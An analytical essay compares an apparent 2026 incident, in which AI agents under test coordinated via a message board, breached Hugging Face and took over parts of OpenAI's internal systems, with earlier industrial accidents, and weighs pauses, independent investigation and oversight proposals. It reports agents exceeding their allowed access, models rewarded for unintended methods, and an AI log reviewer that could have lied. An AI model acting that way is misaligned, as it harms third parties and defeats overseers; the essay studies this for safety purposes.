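Perrow's theory fits only part of the case. Agents in separate tests interacted in ways nobody had planned, which is the complexity he described. But the company had about six weeks from the first observation to the breach, and two weeks from the June alert. Events moved quickly only near the end, when the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

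The case also differs from the shuttle accidents because the agents could learn, whereas NASA's continued flights did not make a damaged O-ring more prone to leak. At OpenAI, the internal model that did most of the hacking had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that models sometimes received rewards after using methods their trainers had not intended. Leaving a known fault in place may therefore have made the behaviour more likely.

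### Was it wrong to let the test run?

The decision of 27 June is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is likely to set off security alarms even when it is working as planned, and the on-call staff may have seen many harmless alerts of the same kind. Without knowing how many, nobody can say how strong a warning this one was. Some headlines also went further than OpenAI did. OpenAI said the signals could have led to an earlier response, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that they could have prevented the breach. Stopping one test might not have prevented a later one from going wrong.

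The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse by saying that the danger was clear only in hindsight. By then staff had confirmed that someone had taken control of an internal service, and they could see how serious that was. They made repairs before resuming, but the agents found another weakness.

Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, OpenAI's staff had an option that looked safe. They could stop the test, since a company can usually run one again later. The main drawback is delay, and four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often ran several evaluations at once, so quickly that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

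### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the scope as 26 June to 13 July. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. The May observation falls outside both periods.

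The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could read the agents' logs only there. Cotra said they learned only on the last day about the complex way the agents organised themselves, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than the week the researchers studied. OpenAI replied that it had supported publication and that the collaboration set "an important precedent".

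The researchers could not read all the logs themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. This gave the investigation a common-cause weakness, because Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes the researchers admitting that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" because the agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

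Before publishing the report, METR had called for more thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted developers to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They could also remove part of the data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Most accident investigators can't test a cause this well, because they can't repeat the events with one decision changed. But retraining would explain only the model's behaviour, so investigators would have to use the interviews to explain the company's.

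### Is deviance becoming normal?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show four mechanisms that also preceded the loss of Challenger, the accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. If they are right, a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

| Mechanism | Evidence they cite | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
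| Production pressure | Studies of an AI race, and governments' statements about national competition | It explains why companies would hurry, but not how they decide on a launch |
| False assurance from past success | Models that passed tests but still behaved in worrying ways | It shows that tests miss problems, but not that earlier successes made managers relax |
| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers who resigned, saying that products came first | Leaders may have known their concerns and disagreed with them |
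| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies that set and enforce their own rules | It shows that oversight is weak, but not that it was once stronger |

Barkett and colleagues also claim that people who urge caution now carry the burden of proof, as they did at NASA. Three of the four works cited for this appeared before ChatGPT, so they cannot be evidence of how today's companies make decisions. The Hugging Face record is stronger evidence, but Barkett and colleagues use it as an example of false assurance, and it is a better example of structural secrecy.

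They acknowledge the limits of their argument. Like the theorists of drift, they chose cases that ended in disaster, and they write that "consistency is not proof". As a useful test, they suggest tracking how companies revise their safety policies. If revisions follow new information about safety, the company is probably learning. If the company loosens its policies after a rival's launch, normalization is more likely. The test would not always give a clear answer, because an accident can both reveal a danger and damage a company's competitive position.

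### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw safety reports for 12 launches. After leaving in autumn 2026, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was "broken". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, he described "perpetual sprints" and objected to *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. He said this "guarantees periodic failures", which a company can no longer accept if one of them might be irreversible.

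He wanted laboratories to run like "nuclear power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

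Robinson saw the company from the inside, so his description of its pace deserves weight, though it is one person's account. His comparison is more useful as a source of individual practices than as a complete model. Nuclear operators and airlines learned much of what they know from accidents, and extra layers help only if no single cause can disable them all. OpenAI's reply is easier to check, because the company did pause.

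### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, another research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access switched off, according to a Russian report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*.

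The second pause suggests that OpenAI had become more cautious, since it stopped after a smaller incident than the attack on Hugging Face. It also shows that the first round of repairs was incomplete. The company alone decided when to start and end each pause, so outsiders had little chance to check whether it was ready to restart.

On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident had prompted the decision. That makes the delay better evidence of foresight than a pause after an accident, although Anthropic's models had hacked real systems during testing earlier in the year. Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

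Compared with the speed of development, however, the delay is short. If a company works twice as fast as the year before but loses six weeks of the year, it still gets about 1.8 times as much done:

- 2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8

Anthropic's caution did not visibly put it at a competitive disadvantage. Its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, 11 days after the company had raised $81 billion on the stock market. One day's trading is weak evidence, and a company with less money might not be able to wait.

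### What could developers borrow?

| Proposal | Precedent | Difficulty for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Protected authority to stop work | Any sailor on a carrier's deck can halt flight operations | Alarms may be very common, and a delay may help a rival |
| No-fault reporting | Pilots report errors in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System | There are so few companies that a report may reveal its source |
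| Outside audit and investigation | The NTSB investigates independently of airlines and their regulator, and publishes its findings | Most of the experts and evidence are inside the companies |

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the power to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. By November OpenAI had built a system, Control Room, that could stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it blocks the models until it is working again. But on 27 June the test continued because staff judged that it could, not because they lacked a fast enough switch. More relevantly, every task involving an agent now needs an approved safety justification. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the task, as SUBSAFE does, though the benefit depends on whether the approver is independent of the project.

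Developers also need a rule for deciding which alarms justify stopping work. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by October, so they could not stop all work for each one. They could rank incidents as the NRC ranks precursors, by how much more would have had to go wrong to cause serious harm. Nobody has good probabilities for this yet, but even a rough ranking would put the takeover of an internal service near the top.

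No-fault reporting would help most with errors that managers do not know about. OpenAI staff had already noticed the message board in May, so the company also needed someone to connect their observation with later ones. In aviation, reports go to analysts at NASA rather than to the regulator that could punish the pilot. An AI version could handle minor events the same way, while a separate law required companies to disclose serious ones. Amodei has proposed public disclosure of serious incidents, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

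He also wants mandatory outside testing, and evaluators inside each company with the same access as employees. These evaluators would see far more than visitors with six days, but they could grow close to the people they were checking. The 737 MAX shows that formal authority does not prevent this, since Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the regulator. METR's researchers acknowledged a milder version of the problem in their report, noting that their work depends on good relationships with the companies.

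Companies may object that outsiders would learn their secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, answers that nuclear and aircraft companies also have secrets to protect and still let assessors in. An auditor would need access both before and after a model's release. Constantin notes that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed for most of the attack. The company had built that model for internal research and never meant to release it.
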